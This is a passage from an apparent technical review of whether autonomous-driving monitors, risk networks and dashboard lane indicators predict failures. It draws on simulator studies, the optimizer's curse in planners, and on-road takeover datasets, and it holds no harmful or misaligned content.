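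Collision labels avoid that problem but introduce another, because the other road users in a recording can't react. If a plan brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind keeps going and hits the planner's car. *AETHER* (2026) measured this effect by running four planners in scenes where the traffic repeated its recorded movements. Between 39% and 47% of episodes ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, and nearly all of those were rear-end collisions. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 episodes, while the number that were its fault did not change significantly. A monitor trained on replayed traffic may therefore learn to treat sensible braking as a sign of failure.

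*AETHER* also found that the four planners ranked in the same order with either kind of traffic, so some comparisons may still hold when the collision label is flawed. But the planners in *AETHER* controlled the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that an open-loop test covers only the situations a human driver got into, while a closed-loop test covers those the planner creates. Testing a monitor on recorded driving has the same limitation. A recording of careful human driving doesn't include the camera's view after the car has drifted half a metre towards the line in low sun, which is when the monitor's score is most needed.

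## Tests in simulators where the car drives itself

A simulator can supply these missing images, because the car goes where the planner steers it. Researchers can also collect hundreds of failures this way without hurting anyone.

### Leaving the track at 30 mph

Grewal and colleagues compared several monitors on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator, where a lane-keeping network, DAVE-2, drove round closed tracks at 30 mph (48 km/h). A failure meant leaving the track. Some failures happened in severe conditions, such as snow at night, that were absent from the network's sunny training data. Others happened in milder rain, fog and snow. In a third group of tests, the weather was sunny but the network had faults deliberately introduced in its training.

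The monitors were ensembles, dropout, SelfOracle (which scores how unfamiliar the image looks) and ThirdEye (which uses attention maps). Grewal and colleagues took the highest score in a one-second window before each failure and counted a catch if it exceeded the alarm threshold. These are the averages over the three groups, one, two and three seconds before the failure:

| Monitor | Recall at 1, 2 and 3 s | Precision at 1, 2 and 3 s | False alarms per hour implied by the threshold |
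|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100, 99, 84% | 100, 100, 89% | 3.6 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100, 98, 88% | 81, 81, 77% | 3.6 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100, 97, 84% | 81, 81, 71% | 3.6 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98, 95, 83% | 39, 38, 34% | 36 |
| SelfOracle | 94, 79, 64% | 67, 60, 53% | 36 |
| ThirdEye | 93, 89, 82% | 25, 25, 24% | 180 |

The last column assumes one-second windows and normal driving. The ensembles look even better there because they caught more failures with a stricter threshold. ThirdEye had the loosest threshold, which partly explains its poor precision. Grewal and colleagues gave each monitor the threshold that worked best on these same failures, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

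The detection rates behind these averages varied widely with the cause of failure. Three seconds before failure, SelfOracle caught 89% of the failures in severe weather but only 41% of those caused by a faulty network, because a sunny image looks normal however badly the network steers. ThirdEye caught 91% of the failures caused by a faulty network. The ensemble of ten caught every failure in severe weather, 87% of those caused by faulty networks, and 79% of those in mild weather. The mild-weather result is probably the most relevant to a car in low sun, because its camera still produces a mostly familiar image.

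The ensembles apparently did not drive the car in these tests. Grewal and colleagues took the drives from an earlier study and trained new networks to compute the ensemble scores. The disagreement they measured is therefore closer to a separate assessment of the situation than to a measure of the driving network's own confidence. This distinction matters most when the driving network is faulty. Several sound networks may disagree because the faulty one has already put the car in an odd position, in which case their disagreement is a useful alarm but comes late.

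The precision figures are based on little normal driving. Grewal and colleagues had three normal runs, one for each group, and also used them to set the thresholds. In a separate timing test, two normal laps produced 11,031 images, or 6 to 12 minutes of driving at 15 to 30 images a second. If each normal run was one lap, the three together lasted 9 to 18 minutes. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate would be 10 to 20 an hour.

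Grewal and colleagues also don't make clear which runs their precision figures come from. They write in one place that they counted false alarms on the normal runs and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If they used only sunny runs, the test can't show whether an ensemble distinguishes fog that leads to a failure from fog that the car handles well, because an alarm that came on in all fog would score just as highly.

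They stopped at three seconds because earlier work in the same simulator had found that this was enough time to avoid a failure at 30 mph. The car travels 40 metres in that time. Three seconds leaves a human driver little margin, since the average takeover at Level 3 takes 2.8 seconds.

SelfOracle did worse in later tests. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares five versions of it on 196 crashes. The two best caught about 55% of them, with a precision of about 37%, and one version caught none. A new method built on the image generator Stable Diffusion reached 72% recall and 66% precision, but its precision was higher only because its test contained 480 safe cases instead of roughly 3,000. It raised false alarms in 15% of safe cases, against about 6% for the best versions of SelfOracle. With as many safe cases as SelfOracle had, its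 precision would have been about 23%.

Research has since moved towards monitors for complete planners. Advani and colleagues list Argus, which checks planned paths and intervenes when it detects a hazard, and REDOUBT, which combines the planner's output uncertainty with a test for unfamiliar internal representations. When a monitor's warnings can change what the car does, they also change which failures remain to be predicted.

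### Recorded crashes and the system's own crashes

The clearest evidence of this comes from SAFER, the world-model planner from Qu and colleagues, which drives among vehicles and pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator. Its risk network estimates each plan's chance of a collision within 1.6 seconds. Qu and colleagues trained the network on about 600 hours of simulated driving with 30,566 collisions, most of them by partly trained drivers.

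On 76 test routes, each driven three times, the planner's penalty for predicted risk cut collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km and raised the share of routes completed without a collision from 38% to 50%. After further training on its own driving and on extra pedestrian scenes, the final system hit 5.5 pedestrians and 16 vehicles per 100 km.

Qu and colleagues then tested whether the risk network could predict crashes. From the training data, they drew 150 three-second stretches of safe driving and 450 collisions, 150 each for vehicles, pedestrians and other contacts. Every tenth of a second, starting three seconds before impact, the network received the recent past and the actions that the recorded driver took next. AUROC was 0.88 three seconds before impact, 0.97 at two seconds and at least 0.998 from 1.1 seconds onwards. The risk estimate never exceeded 0.29 in 4,500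 decisions on the safe stretches, so an alarm threshold of 0.5 would have produced no false alarms.

The score at three seconds is remarkable because the impact was still 1.4 seconds beyond the network's horizon. The correct probability was zero, and the median estimate was close to that, but the network already tended to give slightly higher probabilities before collisions than during safe driving. It was worse at predicting when the collision would happen. When the impact was 1.6 seconds away, in only 56% of cases did the network give a probability above 0.5 that the collision would occur by the correct time. In most of the others, it predicted a later collision.

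This test is easy because the network had trained on the same crashes and received the actions that caused them. A car has access to its own plan, but in normal use it would discard any plan that it predicted would end in a crash. The test also includes only seven and a half minutes of safe driving.

Qu and colleagues also ran a harder test using the final system's own driving. In 228 drives, the system had 68 collisions while moving: 47 with vehicles, 20 with pedestrians and one with a fixed object. This time, the risk network received the plan the system was carrying out.

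| | Recorded collisions | The system's own collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of collisions | 450 | 68 |
| Stretches of safe driving | 150 | 300 |
| AUROC two seconds before impact | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| AUROC 0.1 seconds before impact | at least 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Median probability just before impact | about 1 | below 0.02 |
| Collisions with a probability above 0.5 | 95–97% at any time in the last second | about 5% at any time in the last 1.6 seconds |
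| Highest probability in safe driving | 0.29 | below 0.04 |

Before a typical collision, the system estimated its risk at below 2% right up to the impact. An indicator that changed at an estimated risk of 50% would have shown *confident* throughout about 19 in 20 of these collisions. The estimates still ranked risk well, and AUROC for pedestrians never fell below 0.95.

A low estimated probability of collision can be correct even when a collision follows. If 100 moments looked alike and one led to a collision, 1% would be the right estimate for all of them. The final system had about one collision every 4.5 km, or every 23 minutes at its average speed of 12 km/h, so only about 0.12% of its driving time fell within 1.6 seconds of an impact. But the rarity of collisions can hardly explain estimates below 2% a tenth of a second before impact, when the outcome is nearly certain.

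### Why the remaining crashes come without a warning

The planner uses the same risk estimates to avoid collisions, so the dangers that the network detects tend not to become collisions. Suppose a car meets 100 dangers. Its risk network detects 95 of them, and the planner avoids a collision in 93 of those. The other seven dangers end in collisions, only two of which the network detected in advance. The network therefore detected 95% of the dangers but only 29% of the collisions, and the second figure would be even lower if the planner avoided more of the detected dangers.

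In one of Qu and colleagues' examples, the estimated risk depended on the plan being evaluated. A car was heading for a slower vehicle at 8.7 m/s, and the recorded driver kept accelerating and hit it 1.6 seconds later. The estimated risk of the driver's actions rose to 0.33 just before the impact, while that of the planner's alternative, braking, never exceeded 0.001. If braking would prevent the collision, the low estimate is correct and no warning is needed.

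Avoidance probably explains only part of why so few collisions had a warning. If the network recognised 95% of dangers on new roads, the planner would have to avoid 99.8% of those to leave only 4% of collisions with a warning. The network may also recognise fewer dangers on new drives than in its training data. In addition, the recorded test used an earlier version of the network, and the further training may have lowered all its estimates. Qu and colleagues did not run both versions on both sets of collisions, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

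The planner also tends to choose plans whose risk it has underestimated, as noted earlier. To see why, suppose the estimated risk of every plan is right on average but noisy. Let *R*(*a*) be the true risk of plan *a* and *E*(*a*) the estimate. Call the plan with the lowest true risk *b* and the plan with the lowest estimate *c*. The planner chooses *c*, so in every case

*E*(*c*) ≤ *E*(*b*)

Now take the average over the noise. The plan *b* is the same whatever the noise, so its average estimate equals its true risk, *R*(*b*). No plan has a lower true risk than *b*, which gives

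average *E*(*c*) ≤ *R*(*b*) ≤ average *R*(*c*)

On average, the planner's risk estimate for its chosen plan is therefore no higher than the true risk of the least risky plan, which is no higher than the true risk of the chosen plan. Qu and colleagues prove this for the planner's whole score, and the same steps prove it for risk alone. They identify the effect as the *optimizer's curse*, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

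A case with two plans shows the size of the effect. Plan A has a true risk of 4% and plan B 6%. Each estimate is three percentage points too high or too low, with equal chances, so there are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Chosen plan | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | A | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 9% | A | 1% | 4% |
| 7% | 3% | B | 3% | 6% |
| 7% | 9% | A | 7% | 4% |
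| | | Average | 3% | 4.5% |

Neither estimate is biased, but the planner understates the risk of its own choice by a third. The gap grows with the noise and the number of similar plans. With ten equally risky plans and independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.5 standard deviations too low, and with 100 plans it is 2.5 too low. If one plan is clearly safest, the planner picks it despite the noise, and the effect disappears.

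The proof describes a simpler planner than SAFER. It assumes a fixed list of plans, whereas SAFER generates new plans around the best ones from the first round, then carries out a weighted average of the leading plans. SAFER's score also includes expected reward, so some of the overestimate may concern progress along the route rather than risk. Similar plans also share errors. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian, it will underestimate the risk of every plan that passes through the pedestrian's position, and choosing among them makes little difference.

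There is some direct evidence that the chosen plans looked safer than they were. SAFER's options always include a default plan from a network that imitates an expert driver. At 315 moments, the risk network gave this plan a collision probability above 0.5. In 98% of these moments, the planner then carried out a plan that the network rated as safe, and in 92% no collision followed within three seconds. So a collision followed about 25 of the moments, and in at least 19 of these the network had rated the chosen plan as safe. This count is only suggestive, because several of these moments may belong to the same collision and later decisions may have caused some of the collisions.

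The default plan's estimate might be a better warning than the chosen plan's, because the planner didn't pick the default plan for its low estimate. But on these figures, about 92% of such warnings would not be followed by a collision within three seconds.

### Whether a lower threshold would recover the warning

The threshold of 0.5 was arguably too high. The estimates still contained information two seconds before impact (AUROC 0.89). The estimate stayed below 0.04 at every safe moment, so a developer could set the alarm at 0.04 and have no false alarms in the test.

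An alarm set at 0.04 would miss most collisions at any given moment, because at every point before impact more than half of them had a probability below 0.02. A lower threshold would catch more collisions but would also cause false alarms during safe driving. Under the same bell-curve assumption as in the previous section, an AUROC of 0.89 gives 28% recall at a 1% false alarm rate, and 90% recall requires a 33% false alarm rate. The true recall at strict thresholds may be somewhat higher, because a few collisions scored far above any safe moment.

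Finding no false alarms in 300 stretches of driving is also weak evidence, because the true rate could still be 1% of stretches. If each stretch lasted three seconds, that would be 12 false alarms an hour.

The right alarm threshold also changes between versions of the network. In safe driving, the highest estimate was 0.29 for the earlier version and below 0.04 for the final one. An alarm set just above 0.29 for the earlier version would have stayed off before nearly all of the final system's collisions. A developer would therefore need new collisions after every update to choose a new threshold. SAFER produces one every 23 minutes in the simulator, but a car that fails once in 100 hours would take 6,800 hours to produce 68.

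If the planner also responds to the lower threshold, it will avoid the plans that now exceed that threshold, and most of the remaining collisions will again come from plans below it.

CoSel, the system that Li and colleagues built to combine a car's detections with those of roadside sensors, allows a test without this feedback. It leaves an ordinary planner alone unless the predicted risk of a collision in the next four seconds exceeds a set limit, and then picks the nearest plan that passes. Li and colleagues recorded the ordinary planner driving by itself in 53 scenarios, 11 of which ended in a collision, and worked out afterwards when each limit would have raised a flag:

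| Risk limit | Collisions flagged beforehand (of 11) | Median warning time | Share of time flagged in scenarios without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.9 s | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 2.3 s | 5.4% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4.75 s | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 5.85 s | 11.4% |

Here, lowering the threshold does restore the warning. The lower threshold catches all 11 collisions with nearly six seconds' notice, but also gives almost seven minutes of false alarms per hour. However, the planner in these drives did not receive the risk estimates, so it had not already used them to avoid the collisions that were easiest to predict. The sample is also too small to reliably distinguish catching 8 collisions from catching all 11, and the false alarms came from only six scenarios.

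Acting on a sensitive alarm can itself keep the car from finishing its route. In an earlier design, Li and colleagues let a trained risk scorer veto plans before the planner had finished ranking them, and it did so at 49% of decisions. On the first six routes, the share of the route the car completed fell from 93.6% to 74.5%, and they stopped the test.

### Predicted and observed risk

Li and colleagues also checked whether CoSel's probabilities were right, using two simulated towns not used in its training. At each of 5,962 moments, they projected the car forward for four seconds at 15 different constant speeds. They compared the predicted risks with how often these paths met another road user's recorded path.

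CoSel overstated the danger when it predicted mid-range risks. Besides the gap at 35% already mentioned, the actual risk was 46% when the predicted risk was 65%, and 57% when it was 75%. CoSel's 30% driving limit therefore allows an actual risk of about 20%. These errors make the car more cautious than its designers intended, and a correction curve could remove most of them.

The errors in the lowest risk estimates are more serious. Of the paths with a predicted risk of exactly zero, 7.1% led to a collision when the system used only the car's own detections. Adding roadside detections reduced this to 2.9%, and adding other vehicles' data reduced it to 2.4%. The warning light in the earlier example should change at a risk of 0.1%, but with these estimates it would show *confident* on paths with at least 24 times that risk. The paths were artificial, and a sensible planner would avoid many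 of them, but a planner that selects paths with low predicted risk will also tend to select paths whose risk is underestimated.

On 85 test routes, CoSel had 31 collisions with other road users, and in 27 of them the ordinary planner's choice had exceeded the risk limit at some point in the last three seconds. This differs from the SAFER result partly because Li and colleagues assessed the plan before CoSel replaced it, whereas Qu and colleagues assessed the plan that SAFER carried out. Another reason is that the limit was easy to exceed. The planner's choice exceeded it at 21% of all decisions, and the car makes 15 decisions in three seconds. If these were independent, 97% of all three-second stretches would contain at least one choice that exceeded the limit. They are far from independent, so the real share is lower, but without that figure the 27 out of 31 can't count as evidence of good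 prediction.

In 19 of the 31 collisions, another road user hit the car from behind or the car was standing still. Even with a warning, a driver could have done little about many of these.

A trained scorer can do well on recorded data and still give poor warnings, as Li and colleagues' results show. Their scorer predicted contact within two seconds with an AUROC of 0.945 on recorded moments it had not trained on. They then tested it on 19 collisions from closed-loop driving in which a pedestrian stepped into the lane. It flagged one of them one to two seconds before impact when it used the car's own detections, and nine when it used roadside detections and measured speeds.

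The planner had not used this scorer while driving, so the selection effect can't explain the failure. Roadside sensors helped so much because the car often detected the pedestrian too late, if at all. The collisions were also much harder cases than the average recorded moment. A competent planner handles the easy dangers with or without a monitor, so a monitor's AUROC on all driving is a poor guide to its performance on the few cases that remain.

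### Uncertainty that the planner did not use

A system can also compute its uncertainty correctly and still drive on. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) reports tests of openpilot, a Level 2 motorway assistant from the American company Comma AI that owners install in their own cars. The researchers connected its software to the CARLA simulator and ran ten-second drives among five other vehicles, varying the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. They counted a drive as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

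Failures were rare, about one in 10,000 simulations, so Norden and colleagues searched for them in stages. They began with several hundred random drives, discarded the safest, replaced them with variations of the more dangerous ones and repeated the process. The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities of the stages:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage)

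If one drive in ten passes each stage, four stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. A network trained on the failures found this way then generated more. Together, the two steps needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling to reach the same precision. The estimated failure rate was one per 1,250 miles, or one every 28 hours or so at the simulated speed of 72 km/h.

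Many of the failures happened in heavy rain or with the sun shining directly into the camera, when Openpilot's vision system was very uncertain about the vehicle ahead and the lane boundaries. In one crash, the vision system located the car ahead precisely until the sun blinded the camera, then correctly gave a wide range of possible positions. But the planner used the average of that range, which had shifted forward, so the road ahead seemed clearer than it was and the car accelerated into the vehicle in front.

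Norden and colleagues point out that neither part failed badly by itself, and that testing each separately would not have revealed the problem. A planner that kept its distance from the whole range of positions, or a light that came on when the range widened, might have prevented the crash. Norden and colleagues did not count how often the vision system was equally uncertain and nothing happened, so the study doesn't show how well such a light would work in general.

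Openpilot has changed a lot since 2019. Its driving model now estimates the probability that the driver will disengage the system, though Wang and colleagues found those estimates weak on real roads. The simulated version also lacked the radar that most cars with openpilot use to detect vehicles ahead, so a real car might have avoided some of the crashes.

### How far simulator results carry over

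The missing radar is one example of how a simulator can be unrealistic. Norden and colleagues note that no search method can correct for a simulator with unrealistic images or drivers. Their failure rate of one in 1,250 miles applies to their simulated motorway, and the rate on a real one would differ if drivers braked later or glare looked different.

Simulated road users can create collisions that rarely happen on real roads. In the staged scenarios on Li and colleagues' test routes, pedestrians follow a script and do not react. One scenario puts a pedestrian in the lane behind the car, who runs along it at 3 m/s and hits any car that slows down. With normal sensors, CoSel hit 13 pedestrians in the staged scenarios, nine of them with the side of the moving car. A monitor trained on such crashes may learn patterns that are specific to the script. Qu and colleagues penalized their model for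 rating harder braking as riskier, but they dropped this penalty for the final stage of training in a second simulator, because the recorded traffic there does not react and braking can cause a rear-end collision.

Perception in simulator tests is often more accurate than it would be on the road. SAFER's result of 0.89 in CARLA was obtained with an exact overhead map that placed every nearby vehicle correctly. Li and colleagues used simulated cameras but assumed that messages from roadside sensors arrive without delay or loss.

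The simulated cars also drove slowly. Grewal and colleagues' car travelled at 48 km/h, Li and colleagues' routes had a speed limit of 29 km/h, and SAFER averaged 12 km/h, including stops. At 130 km/h, a car travels 108 metres in three seconds, and a hazard at that distance covers far fewer pixels in the camera image. None of the three studies tested a warning ten seconds ahead, though a Level 3 car may have to keep driving for that long after a takeover request.

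Failures were much more common in these simulations than on real roads, so the precision figures do not apply there. The staged search that Norden and colleagues used could help, because it tracks how likely each failure is. A developer could run a monitor on both the failures and a random sample of safe drives, weight each drive by its probability, and estimate precision at a realistic failure rate. The estimate would still depend on how closely the simulated glare and drivers resemble real ones.

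## Evidence from cars on public roads

Studies on public roads involve real drivers and real conditions such as glare, but researchers can't let a car fail just to check whether its warning was right. They have to rely on what the dashboard showed, when drivers took over and what investigators learned after crashes.

### Thirteen production models and a second camera

Lane keeping assist steers a car back towards the middle of its lane. The share of new American vehicles that came with it rose from 1.4% in model year 2015 to 86.3% in 2023, according to figures that Yang and colleagues cite. The dashboard symbol that shows the system has detected lane markings is therefore probably the most common confidence indicator on the road.

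To test it, Yang and colleagues used comma 3X recordings from a collection of difficult driving. The comma 3X, which drivers mount on the windscreen, stores the messages on the car's internal network, including the lane status that the car sends to the dashboard. It also runs openpilot's vision model on its own camera, which gives a second estimate of how visible the lane lines are. After removing lane changes, very slow driving and data they couldn't decode reliably, they had 39,800 seconds (11 hours) of recordings from eight Toyota and Lexus models, four Hyundai models and one Honda.

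The first test was whether the display responds to the road. A statistical model given only the vehicle's identity predicted the display with an AUROC of 0.73. Adding the state of the markings, light, speed, traffic and curvature raised this only to 0.80. Toyotas showed *not detected* in 21% of seconds on faded markings but 31% on clear ones, the opposite of what a driver would expect. The Honda showed it in one of 1,475 seconds at night. That could be correct, since headlights can make reflective markings stand out, but the display alone isn't enough to confirm this.

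### Estimating recall without knowing the truth

Nobody knows whether the markings were visible enough in each second. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assess tests for a disease that no test identifies with certainty. Yang and colleagues used a method from medical research, a latent-class model, which estimates the accuracy of several imperfect signals from how often they agree.

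They used three yes-or-no signals for each second:

- whether the car's display showed *not detected*
- whether openpilot's confidence in the lane line was below 0.5
- whether the driver steered unusually hard within the next three seconds

The model assumes that every second is either good or degraded, and that the three signals make their errors independently once that state is fixed. If *π* is the share of degraded seconds, the expected share of any pattern of signals is

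P(pattern) = *π* × P(display | degraded) × P(openpilot | degraded) × P(steering | degraded) + (1 − *π*) × P(display | good) × P(openpilot | good) × P(steering | good)

Take the pattern in which the display shows *detected*, openpilot's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard. With the values that Yang and colleagues estimated, its expected share is

0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71 + 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94 ≈ 4.6%

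An algorithm adjusts the unknown values until the expected shares of all the patterns match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Three yes-or-no signals make eight patterns. Their shares must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the share of degraded seconds and two error rates for each signal. Estimating them uses all seven numbers, which leaves none to test the independence assumption.

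| | All | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of seconds degraded | 13% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| Recall of the display | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Specificity | 84% | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| Precision | 30% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Low-confidence episodes never reported | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

The 95% interval for overall recall is 34% to 62%. An episode here is a period of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stays low. A silent second is one in which confidence is low while the display shows *detected*.

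When the display did report an episode, it usually changed at once, with a median delay of zero seconds (one second for the Honda). So the display misses episodes rather than reporting them late. It also gives no advance notice. In the car heading into low sun, even a perfect display of this kind would change only once the lane markings were already hard to see.

### How much a driver learns from the display

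Before looking at the dashboard, a driver in this sample could assume an 87% chance that the lane was visible enough. If the display shows *detected*, the chance becomes

0.84 × 0.87 / (0.84 × 0.87 + 0.53 × 0.13) ≈ 91%

or 92% with unrounded estimates. *Not detected* raises the chance of degraded visibility from 13% to 30%. In a Toyota, *detected* raises the chance of good visibility only from 86% to 89%. In the Honda, the same word raises it from 95% to 99%.

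For a signal with two values, AUROC is the average of recall and specificity. That gives about 0.66 for all the cars together and 0.89 for the Honda. A different warning threshold can't fully explain the gap, because moving a threshold raises either recall or specificity and lowers the other, and the Honda's display was better on both.

These cars were in difficult driving, and Yang and colleagues warn that precision would be lower on ordinary trips. Suppose that only 1% of seconds are degraded and the display's error rates stay the same:

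precision = 0.47 × 0.01 / (0.47 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99) ≈ 3%

*Detected* would then raise the chance of good visibility from 99% to 99.4%. The Honda's precision would be about 29%.

The 3% precision is probably too low, because the false alarm rate may well be below 16% where the markings are easy to see. At 16%, the display would show *not detected* for nine or ten minutes of every hour on good roads. At a false alarm rate of 1%, precision would be 32%. Only recordings of ordinary driving could show which figure is closer.

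### Whether openpilot is a fair reference

The state that the model estimates is close to openpilot's own confidence, which was low in 80% of the seconds that the model treats as degraded and in about 1% of the others. A direct count gives nearly the same result as the model. The factory display showed *not detected* in 1,818 of the 4,054 seconds with low openpilot confidence, or 45%. The finding is therefore a measure of how often the display matched openpilot when openpilot could not detect the lane well.

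Some of the silent seconds may reflect openpilot's trouble with tight corners rather than a factory system that had lost the lane. Openpilot's confidence was low mostly at low speeds and in curves. Once Yang and colleagues adjusted for those and other conditions, low-contrast, faded and blocked markings no longer had a statistically significant effect on it. The driver was steering in 78% of silent seconds, usually through a sharp turn, at a median speed of 29 km/h.

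Sharp turns also undermine the independence assumption, because drivers steer hard in them and openpilot's confidence tends to be low. The two signals can therefore appear together even when the markings are clearly visible. After Yang and colleagues accounted for road curvature, hard steering was no more common after silent seconds than after seconds in which both systems detected the lane. Hard steering therefore adds little independent evidence about whether the markings were visible.

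Yang and colleagues did test a different violation, in which the display and openpilot tend to make the same mistakes because they monitor the same road. They couldn't determine the strength of this tendency from the data, so they assumed 25%, 50% and 100% of its largest possible value. The display's estimated recall fell to 42%, 39% and 45%, respectively. When they varied the cut-off for low confidence between 0.3 and 0.7, estimated recall stayed between 45% and 50%.

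The method could miss the most dangerous shared mistake entirely. If both cameras follow the bright strip of tar from the earlier example, the display shows *detected*, openpilot's confidence is high, and the driver may not yet have noticed anything. The model would then most likely classify that second as good.

The comparison between makes also needs caution. The Honda figures come from a single model and 80 clips, with only about 220 degraded seconds, and the makes drove on different roads. Yang and colleagues also applied the same 0.5 cutoff to Honda's probability signal and openpilot's, which may have helped the two agree. Even so, missing 10% of episodes instead of half is a large difference, and it suggests that other manufacturers could report much more than they do.

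### Lateral movement after a silent second

When visibility is poor, a car can still hold its lane for several seconds using a good earlier estimate, so Yang and colleagues looked at what the car did in the next three seconds. They focused on the 22% of silent seconds, or 48 seconds per hour of driving, in which the driver applied little steering force and probably left the steering to the car.

The standard deviation of the car's position in the lane had a median of 12.2 cm after these seconds, compared with 4.2 cm after comparison seconds in which the display showed *detected* and openpilot was also confident. Much of that gap comes from differences in speed, curves and vehicle model. After adjustment for those differences, the standard deviation was still 5.4 cm, or about 60%, larger. The car's position varied by more than 50 cm from side to side after 46% of these seconds and 6% of the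 comparison seconds. On straight roads, the figures were 36% and 3%.

Part of this difference may be measurement error. The position comes from openpilot's lane lines, which are noisier when its confidence is low, and the silent seconds were chosen because its confidence was low. Yang and colleagues answer that the difference was as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are most reliable. But openpilot's confidence was also low in those silent seconds, so measurement error could still explain part of the difference. They suggest repeating the test with high-precision positioning and a lane-level map.

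A car can move across a 50 cm range without leaving its lane. If it has 0.9 metres between its wheels and the line when centred, it can move 50 cm towards the line and still be 40 cm away from it.

If we take the measurements at face value, openpilot's confidence was a modest three-second predictor of large sideways movements in cars whose own display gave no warning. Its precision was 46%, but its recall was much poorer. On the published figures, about 860 large movements followed seconds in which neither system indicated a problem (6% of about 14,000 comparable seconds), while about 230 followed seconds in which only openpilot did. Roughly four in five large movements therefore came without an indication from either system.

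### Why drivers take over

Takeovers happen many times an hour and are easy to find in a car's data, which makes them a tempting substitute for failures. The largest collection discussed here, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers that Wang and Zhou gathered from 99 vehicle models. Each record covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. About two-thirds of the records come from manufacturers' own systems rather than openpilot.

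Drivers were turning in 4,192 of these clips, stopping for a light or sign in 3,090 and changing lanes in 2,581. After manual review, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 clips in which the driver continued in the lane or behind another vehicle. These are not necessarily system failures, since a driver may take over out of caution, habit or impatience.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers that stood out for small safety margins, abrupt motion or a strong reaction by the driver. In 323 of them, the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. Another 58 of the 749 involved poorly visible lane lines, and 82 involved another vehicle cutting in.

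The 97 cases are the closest in the collection to documented perception failures, though Wang and Zhou could not tell whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault. These cases make up one in 170 takeovers, and there may be more among the takeovers outside this review.

One way to get closer to competence is to compare the car with a human driver. Wang and Zhou measured *looming*, the closing speed divided by the gap to the vehicle ahead. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers after which the driver kept following the same vehicle. They then placed this simulated driver in the assisted car's situation one second earlier, let the vehicle ahead move as it really did, and compared the results:

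excess looming = max(0, observed looming − simulated looming)

Suppose the assisted car is 40 metres behind a van and closing at 5 m/s, so its looming is 0.125 per second. The simulated driver would have braked a little, leaving a gap of 40.2 metres and a closing speed of 4.6 m/s. That gives a looming of 0.114 per second, so the assisted car's looming is 0.011 higher. Each additional 0.01 of this excess raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%.

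The measure needs no access to the driving software, but adding it to a model that already used speed, closing speed and looming raised the AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.765.

### Predicting a takeover before the driver moves

The BATON benchmark has two tasks. In the *detection* task, a model receives the last five seconds of data, including the driver's pedal and steering inputs, and predicts whether the assistance will switch off soon. If the driver is already pressing the brake, the model can infer the answer from that alone. For the *anticipation* task, Wang and colleagues removed the pedal and steering inputs and ended the data at least one second before the driver's first action.

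They prepared test samples for prediction horizons of one, three and five seconds but published scores only for three. The results for that horizon do show how many takeovers a model caught at different warning times. With the alarm set to allow one false alarm per hour, the version that also used the driver's posture achieved the following:

| Warning at least this long before the takeover | Caught in the detection task (of 217) | Caught in the anticipation task (of 92) |
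|---|---|---|
| Any | 28% | 2% |
| 1 second | 27% | 2% |
| 2 seconds | 22% | 1% |
| 3 seconds | 12% | 0% |

The 2% represents two takeovers. Wang and colleagues also report average precision. For random guessing, this equals the share of samples that precede a takeover. Average precision was 0.51 for detection, compared with 0.12 for guessing, and 0.07 for anticipation, compared with 0.035 for guessing. They tried adding up to a minute of earlier data, using video from both the road and the cabin, and using larger networks, but none of these changes raised the anticipation score above 0.07.

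If a driving automation system failed once every 100 hours, a monitor that matched the detection result on failures would raise about 360 false alarms for every failure it caught, and one that matched the anticipation result would raise about 4,600.

Wang and colleagues also tested a predictor already in use, the disengagement estimates from openpilot's driving model. On the five test routes with suitable logs, its average precision in the detection task was 0.29, compared with 0.12 for guessing and 0.77 for their own model. The comparison favours their model because it received the driver's pedal and steering signals, whereas openpilot's works mainly from camera images. The anticipation task would allow a fairer comparison, but these routes contained only three takeovers that could be used for it.

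This doesn't show that cars can't predict their own failures. The driver acted first in at least 92.5% of BATON's takeovers, and drivers can take over for reasons unrelated to the car's competence, such as pulling into a petrol station. Wang and colleagues think that tracking the driver's gaze or physiology offers the best chance of improvement. That might predict takeovers better, but it would measure the driver's intentions, which help predict the car's failures only if the driver has noticed that the car is about to fail.

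The benchmark is also less varied than its 99 vehicle models suggest. In 96% of its transitions between manual and assisted driving, openpilot steered while the car's own cruise control controlled the speed. Five of the 150 drivers supplied 31% of the hours.

### The outcome that a takeover hides

Even when the driver takes over because of danger, the recording can't show whether the car would have failed. Statisticians call this censoring, because the observation ends before the outcome of interest can occur.

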